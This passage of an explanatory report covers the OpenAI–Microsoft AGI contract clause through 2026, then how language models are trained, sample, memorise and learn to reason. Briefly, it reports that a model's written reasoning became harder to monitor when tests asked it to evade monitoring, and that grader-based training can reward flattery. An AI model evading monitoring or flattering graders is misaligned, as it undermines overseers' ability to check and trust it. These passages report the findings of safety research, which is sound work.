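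California Insider reports that the target would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation, until Microsoft had received the full amount. Four such increases would have raised it from 92 billion to about 191 billion dollars before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' entitlement, as the reported wording implies, it would have risen too. The same system might then have qualified as AGI in 2025 but not in 2029.

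This condition favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Digital Watch suggested that Microsoft might keep its access for a decade or more. The condition makes sense as protection for an investor, because OpenAI could not withdraw its best technology from Microsoft until that technology could earn enough to repay Microsoft.

Defining AGI by the ability to generate $100 billion in profits did not settle who would decide whether OpenAI had reached it. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could make that decision, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Such a declaration was possible even if OpenAI was years away from its first profit, because a board could in principle forecast $100 billion for a system that had not yet earned anything. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes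 Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) likewise describes a decision by OpenAI's board as the only risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030. This is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's account, in which a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

### An unsold genius and a profitable advertisement picker

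Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the threshold is profit or capability. Suppose a developer builds a system that does nearly every office job better than the people who hold those jobs, but uses it only in its own laboratories because it fears misuse. The system would immediately meet a capability threshold, but it would never meet a profit threshold because it earns no money from customers.

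The reported wording would require someone to estimate what the unsold system could earn. That depends on much besides its abilities, including the cost of running it and whether a competitor has one as good. If two companies finished equally able systems in the same month, competition might push prices down so far that neither ever made $100 billion, while a company with the only such system might make that much in a few years. The same system could therefore count as AGI under this wording in one market but not in another.

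Suppose another company has a program that only chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a very popular website. It can't write a sentence or add up a bill, but over enough years it could bring in $100 billion in profit. If profit were the only test, the program would count as AGI, even though it would fall far short on any test of capability.

The joint definition that The Decoder describes would have excluded the advertising program, because a system had to meet both the capability condition and the profit condition. It would also have excluded the unsold system, however capable it was. Adding a profit condition to a capability condition can't make a narrow product count as AGI, but it can delay recognition of a capable system, which was convenient for Microsoft.

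Profit has the advantage that auditors can measure it. Two companies that disagree about whether a model outperforms people at most work might still agree on what it earned last year. The reported wording lost much of that advantage because it was based on what systems *could* earn.

### The expert panel of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Microsoft then held roughly 27% of it, worth about $135 billion. The two companies also published new terms. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would still decide whether to declare that AGI had been reached, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any such declaration.

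Microsoft would have lost much less than before from a verified declaration of AGI. Its rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its exclusive rights would still have ended with AGI, including the right of its cloud service, Azure, to be the only host of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). OpenAI would also have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.

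Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have lasted through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The companies counted models meant only for internal use as research, so a highly capable model that OpenAI kept for internal use would have fallen into the only category of technology to which Microsoft could lose its rights entirely.

OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft still stood to lose, but Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict. On paper, about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft would still have belonged to Microsoft as a shareholder. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power, but the limit was far above what the leading models of the time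 had needed.

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the published terms gave it no way to begin an inquiry itself. The companies also did not say who would sit on the panel. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* points out that this also left the experts' criteria open. The choice of experts would have depended on the criteria, since a machine learning specialist can judge whether a model writes good software but has no special skill at forecasting $100 billion in profits.

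It is unclear whether the profit threshold survived. The reported figure was the maximum that early investors could receive, and the restructuring appears to have removed that maximum. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all shareholders now own ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. The companies' announcement did not reveal whether they had kept $100 billion as a standalone figure, gone back to the charter's wording or written something new.

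On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman said it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 than to try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* replied that OpenAI would have to satisfy at least Microsoft. The Decoder found it ironic that Altman and Nadella had both played down AGI milestones that year and then made billions of dollars depend on one.

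### From the panel to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not publish the definition. The October terms therefore still applied, including the panel and what each company would gain or lose from a declaration of AGI. Amazon now also stood to gain, because a verified declaration would have ended Azure's exclusive rights to the API.

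Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published new terms without the AGI condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud prompted the negotiations, because Microsoft thought the plan might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
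|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Clouds that can host OpenAI's API | Azure, with few exceptions, until AGI | Any, though products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
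| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, as The Decoder reports | None |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage as before, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives as 20%. Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* and Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. They are very probably right, because under the published terms, a declaration of AGI would change nothing.

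Microsoft's rights and payments now end on fixed dates. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position but can count on payments through 2030 whatever OpenAI builds, subject to the cap. OpenAI gained the cap and the freedom to sell through any cloud, but it can no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI. In September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, a remark that Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* also reports. This did not put Microsoft's payments at risk, though a year earlier it could have raised questions under the contract.

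### Why a research goal made a poor trigger

OpenAI never invoked the clause, so nobody knows how a board, a panel or a court would have applied it. Over time, the two companies made less of their agreement depend on the word "AGI", and they eventually stopped relying on it.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed their contract to fix the date on which payments would stop, but they had opposite interests in that date. A vague definition of AGI can still guide research, but in the contract it let each company argue for the date it preferred.

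A contract can work even when its terms are vague. Many contracts require "reasonable" efforts, and courts can usually decide whether someone met that standard because they have centuries of earlier cases to consult, but they have no such cases for AGI. The Musk trial could have started to provide some, but Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* portrays AGI as important to the case but little discussed directly.

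The clause may still have been useful to OpenAI as a threat. Fortune describes OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. OpenAI did obtain better terms in 2025 and 2026, though it also had other leverage, including Amazon's interest. A clause that named its tests and judges would have been easier to enforce, but OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to choose those tests in 2019, before anyone had built a system that came close to passing them.

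## How a generative model produces content

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft specified what an AGI should achieve, but not how it should work. Nearly all the systems that developers now put forward as AGI candidates are built around a language model. A language model takes in text and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It writes by repeating this calculation.

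### From text to weights

TypewriterLM is a convenient example because its developers published how they built it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained it only on English text from 1700 to 1913, so that researchers could study the past using a model with no knowledge of later events. It is small by current standards, but its training follows the usual steps.

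The researchers first divided the text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". They stopped at 32,000 distinct tokens, by which point a common word usually has its own token and a rare one takes several. Their collection came to about 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

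The model has 7.24 billion weights, which start out as random numbers. In each training step it receives stretches of text, up to 8,192 tokens long, and calculates probabilities for the next token at every position. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

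Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it based on the preceding tokens, and $N$ is the number of positions. A token assigned a probability of 0.67 adds about 0.4 to the sum, one assigned 0.09 adds about 2.4, and one assigned 1 would add nothing. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens would have an average loss of about 10.4, which is roughly where training starts.

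The computer then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. Luo and colleagues used AdamW, a common refinement that adjusts the step separately for each weight. They repeated the process over about 140 billion tokens, or 2.6 passes through the collection. Nobody wrote grammar or history into TypewriterLM, and any information its weights contain about verbs or Napoleon is there because it made the next token easier to predict.

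The loss can also show where a model's knowledge ends. Luo and colleagues calculated a version of it, which they call "surprisingness", on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprisingness rose for events after 1913, but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on modern text.

At this stage a model can only continue a text. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may well add another exam question instead of answering. Luo and colleagues therefore trained TypewriterLM further on pairs of instructions and replies, and one version needed only 1,000 pairs. Commercial chatbots get far more training after the first stage, but they still write their replies one token at a time.

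### From scores to sentences

When someone uses the model, the network first gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, which can be any number. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The train arrived at the" and only three tokens are possible: "station" with a score of 2, "platform" with 1 and "coast" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are then about 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which raises the probability of "station" to 0.87. A temperature of 2 halves the scores and makes the probabilities more even.

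| Token | Score | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | At $T = 1$ | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| station | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| platform | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| coast | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks "station" about two times in three. Developers can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, top-p sampling removes "coast" from the example, and the probabilities of the other two tokens rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token.

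Users can't always adjust these settings. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of research papers written by language models, used a temperature of 0.8 for the older GPT-4o but set none for two newer OpenAI models that reason before they answer.

The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The model cannot go back and change a token, though it can write a correction later. The reply ends when the software draws a token that marks the end.

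Many image generators use diffusion, which refines the whole picture at each step, whereas a language model adds to a text piece by piece. In training, developers add random noise to pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint speckle to pure static, and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats, often dozens of times, until an image is left. A written description, converted into numbers, goes into the network at every step and guides the result.

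### Copying, recombining and generalising

The common claim that generative AI only recombines existing material is true in a trivial sense, since every English book recombines the same 26 letters. New sentences are also easy to produce, because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can be arranged in about $10^{90}$ ways, while TypewriterLM's training text contained only about $5 \times 10^{10}$ tokens. The claim would be more useful if it specified how large the reused pieces are and whether the model can do anything besides reuse them.

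Generative models use verbatim memorisation, recombination and generalisation, in proportions that vary a good deal. Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a long passage from the training data. Recombination means putting familiar pieces into an arrangement that the data did not contain. Generalisation means handling a case correctly when neither the case nor its answer was in the data, for example by applying a rule.

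The best evidence on memorisation comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. Because the probabilities of the tokens multiply, a 50-token passage in which each token had a 90% chance would be reproduced exactly only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%.

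The results varied widely by book. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least an even chance of appearing word for word covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its training data. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model could produce nearly the whole of *Harry Potter*. But for most of the 200 books, passages with even a 0.1% chance of appearing word for word covered less than 2% of the text. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a $10^{-13}$% chance of appearing, so coincidence cannot explain the *Harry Potter* result. The figures are probably underestimates, because a passage with one word changed counts as a failure.

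*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) illustrates recombination with a toy case. The training set has two images, one all black and one all white. A diffusion model that fitted them perfectly would produce only those two. A model that uses only the 3 × 3 pixels around each point produces a vast number of black-and-white patchworks, in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Each pixel follows a patch of a training image, but the pictures as wholes are new because the model never processes enough of an image at once to copy it.

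The new arrangements a model produces are not always good. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared counts of unfamiliar word sequences with expert readers' judgements and found that language models' more unfamiliar passages often made less sense in context, so counting new sequences is a poor way to measure creativity.

To test generalisation, researchers need to know exactly what the training data contained. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime number as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which wraps around to 3. For the prime 113, there are 12,656 such problems. Song and Ye trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a random half and tested them on the other 6,328. A guess would be right less than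 1% of the time, but models above a certain size solved nearly all of the unseen problems.

By Song and Ye's formula, a model would need about 55,000 weights to store the training answers one by one, and doing so would not have helped it with the unseen problems. The smallest models that succeeded had slightly fewer weights, so they must have found something more compact than a list. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye attribute this to larger models memorising the same data much faster, so that they can finish before the rule emerges. In their fitted curve, memorising took about 3,100 passes when the data would fill half of a model's capacity, and about 37 when it would fill a tenth.

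Division has an exact rule, and these models saw half of all possible cases. Language is much less regular, but a language model can't store everything it sees either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. If that carries over to TypewriterLM, it could hold about 26 billion bits, or half a bit for each token in its collection. Even a good compression program needs several bits per token of English, so the model could not store most of the text word for word.

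A language model can memorise text while it is still learning the language. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that by 10,000 training steps, Pythia, an openly documented model, could already reproduce more than 80% of the tokens it would end up memorising. Its score on a test of basic grammar was only then levelling off.

The claim that generative models only recombine existing material is therefore wrong as a general statement. It describes some outputs well, while others are closer to copying. It does not fit the division problems, and it would have to be interpreted very loosely to cover the new mathematical proofs that AI systems have produced.

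### The "stochastic parrots" argument

The best-known version of the complaint appears in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which predates ChatGPT and discusses models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Much of the paper concerns other matters: the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the internet, and datasets too large for anyone to document. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute with the company over the paper.

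"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models have no access to meaning, because language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, and the training data contains only the forms. The paper concludes that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. It argues that readers find the text coherent because people automatically look for a speaker's meaning in any fluent language. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" using probabilities. The paper adds that models had scored well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, and that scores fell when researchers removed the cues.

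"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises concerns about people trusting text because it is fluent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation of his Facebook post turned "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone might have checked the translation if it had read less fluently.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2021, though the step from "only forms" to "no model of the world" was always open to doubt. A person who reads thousands of chess games in notation, without ever seeing a board, could work out where the pieces stand. Experiments can test whether a network does something similar. The "only forms" premise is also less accurate now, because developers train many models on images and sound as well as text.

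Emily Bender put the point more strongly in a later lecture. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to asking a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, this is mistaken, because Song and Ye's models got nearly all of the unseen problems right, and chance alone would have given about 1%. She may have meant that the basic training rewards probable text rather than true text. That is correct, and it is a good reason to check what a model writes, but a model trained this way can still be reliable.

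### The argument that predicting language brings generality

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, starts from the same training method and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes narrow systems as performing tasks that their engineers chose in advance. By 2023, language models could cover almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and, in some cases, handle images and sound. They could also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability, called in-context learning, especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could already run many kinds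 of program.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that training on prediction alone can produce such breadth because the task is special. Being able to multiply helps a model predict what follows "17 × 24 =", and working out who committed the crime helps it predict the last page of a detective story. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that intelligence itself is prediction.

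The two authors also reply to critics like Bender by separating empirical criticisms, which predict that a method will fail, from prescriptive ones, which require a system to be built a certain way however well it performs. They say that an empirical criticism is refuted if the system passes a well-made test, and they see no reason to accept a prescriptive one. This seems right about what a system can do, but it is a weaker reply to Bender's concern about accountability, because a test score does not make anyone answerable for a false statement.

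Other critics thought the announcement premature. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed it in a long line of overexcited predictions, including the 1960s hope that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet. His objection is about how efficiently a system learns, and a system could be very general but learn inefficiently.

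Researchers can test the claim that prediction demands knowledge, and planets make a good test case because physicists know the law behind their motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very well, even for systems it had not seen. They then gave it a little extra training to output the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Its answers instead implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different sets of solar systems. It had evidently found shortcuts that were useful for predicting positions but for little else.

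Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added some noise during training so that small errors did not build up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long history, and it came to represent Newtonian forces.

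These results weaken both arguments. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the deeper law, since a shortcut may predict just as well. But a network trained only on positions can come to represent forces that were absent from its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training can never produce a model of the world. Orbits are much simpler than language, so neither result establishes how much large language models have learned.

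The idea that language is "AGI-complete" has had a more direct test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" of the same design on text from the web. The two did similarly well on basic language and number tasks. If mastering language were enough, the model trained on the older text should also have been able to learn programming from examples. The researchers showed models of both kinds a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem.

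The models trained on old text solved some of the problems but did far worse than the modern models. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The model generalised, since it had to reverse the procedure, but this is far short of what a programmer can do.

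Some later text got into the experiment's collection, and the model knows about the United Nations, but it is unlikely to have learned Python from stray notes about the 1940s. Scanning errors also made the old text harder to learn from, and the scores were still rising slowly as the models grew. Even so, the gap suggests that the generality Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rightly saw in the models of 2023 came largely from the breadth of what people have written online, including a lot of code, and not from mastery of language alone.

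### What a single response lacks

Answering a question leaves a language model in the same state as before, with its weights unchanged. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the software sends the whole conversation through the model again on every turn. A new conversation includes nothing from earlier ones unless the system has stored notes from them and adds those notes to the context window.

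On its own, the model also receives no information about the results of its output, such as whether a cake made from its recipe rose. If it writes a program with a mistake, the mistake stays there until someone runs the program and pastes in the error message, or a harness does this automatically. Next-token training does not by itself provide this feedback, because the loss only compares the model's predictions with existing text.

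A response ends when the model produces the end token. If a user asks a chatbot to get a neglected garden into shape by September, it will write a plan, perhaps a very good one, with pruning in March and planting in May. In March the model will do nothing unless someone prompts it again.

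## How models are trained to reason

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. After pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token, it goes through a further stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, credits research on both stages.

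Models could write out reasoning steps before anyone trained them to do it well. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) reported that the company's PaLM model solved 57% of a set of grade-school word problems when eight worked solutions preceded each question, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. The examples did not change PaLM's weights. The model was imitating the form of a worked solution, and its training had not favoured steps that lead to right answers over steps that only resemble mathematics.

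### Learning from attempts

This kind of reinforcement learning requires problems whose answers software can check. The software might compare a number with an answer key, run a program against tests or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the attempts differ because tokens are drawn at random. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

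A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If $G$ attempts earn the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one.

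The software then makes every attempt with a positive advantage more probable and every attempt with a negative one less probable:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{\partial \ln p(a_i)}{\partial w}$$

Here $a_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, $p(a_i)$ is the probability the model gives it, and $\eta$ again sets the step size. This is a simplified version of GRPO, which also divides by the length of the attempt, limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. Pre-training raises the probability of text that people have written, whereas in this stage the model writes the text itself and the checker determines which attempts to reinforce.

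Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. It can take a great many attempts before training reinforces the useful steps more than the detours.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

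Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek gave the best-known early demonstration of training a model to reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions, and rewarded it only for right answers in the required format. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it checked its own steps more often. The researchers did not reward this checking directly, so it presumably became more common because attempts that included it succeeded more often.

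### Why longer answers help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, about two operations for each weight, so it does more calculation if it writes out steps before answering. A model with 7.24 billion weights, such as TypewriterLM, does about 14 billion operations to produce one token and about 14 trillion to produce a thousand. The written steps also store partial results. To answer 47 × 86 at once, the model has to do the whole multiplication before it produces its first token. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add two numbers that are already in its context window. A longer response also leaves room to correct a mistake.

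Developers can also use computation to have a model attempt a problem several times, then take the most common answer. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Using a separately trained scoring system to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, with about a thousand times as much computation as a single attempt.

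Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 30% of attempts and the right answer in 5%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Longer reasoning also cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context window, such as a stranger's telephone number.

The steps a model writes do not fully record how it reached its answer. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. The company attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

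### Where checkable answers run out

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind recent mathematical results to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include a lot of mathematics and programming, but there is no definite test for a eulogy or for advice about leaving a job. Other tasks have clear outcomes that come too late to be useful in training. For example, it takes years to find out whether a drug works. Some tasks also can't be repeated, since nobody can run the same company several times and compare the results.

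Developers can have people or another model grade such work. But training then favours whatever the grader rates highly, which may include flattery or confident-sounding padding.

A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it is sound, since two mistakes can cancel out and leave the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, is based on the premise that numerical agreement alone does not make an argument valid. It has 63 problems that ask for derivations of published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. Similarly, a program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they cover.

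Answer keys are sometimes wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems with answers from experts. The researchers initially marked Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly, then looked more closely and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Using those answers to grade the model during training would have penalised it for correct solutions.

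A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties because a computer can check every step, not just the conclusion. This makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. The GRPO formula gives some reason to suspect the latter, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong.

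The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems in a test. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, then for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A 5% chance per attempt therefore becomes $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$, or about 99%, over 100 attempts. In practice, $p$ is unknown, so researchers generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that would include at least one of them:

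$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two right attempts out of eight, pass@4 comes to $1 - 15/70$, or about 79%.

One model can solve more problems than another when each gets a single attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets a hundred. Suppose that before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, and that after training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With a hundred independent attempts at each problem, it would solve about 99% of them before training and 80% after.

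| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On one programming benchmark, training raised the single-attempt score from about 24% to 28%, but at 128 attempts the original model solved about half the problems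 and the trained model about 43%. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

A model given many attempts could reach a right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would hit the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read through solutions to some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one with sound reasoning, and the programming result is difficult to explain by guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the steps are right, with another language model judging the steps. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed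 ahead of the original model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. This result depends on how well the judge can spot a bad step.

Other replies tested whether longer or better-designed training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, much longer than was usual at the time. Its average score on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, and it solved some kinds of task that the original model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original model was already good, pass@k at high $k$ stayed level or fell, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view.

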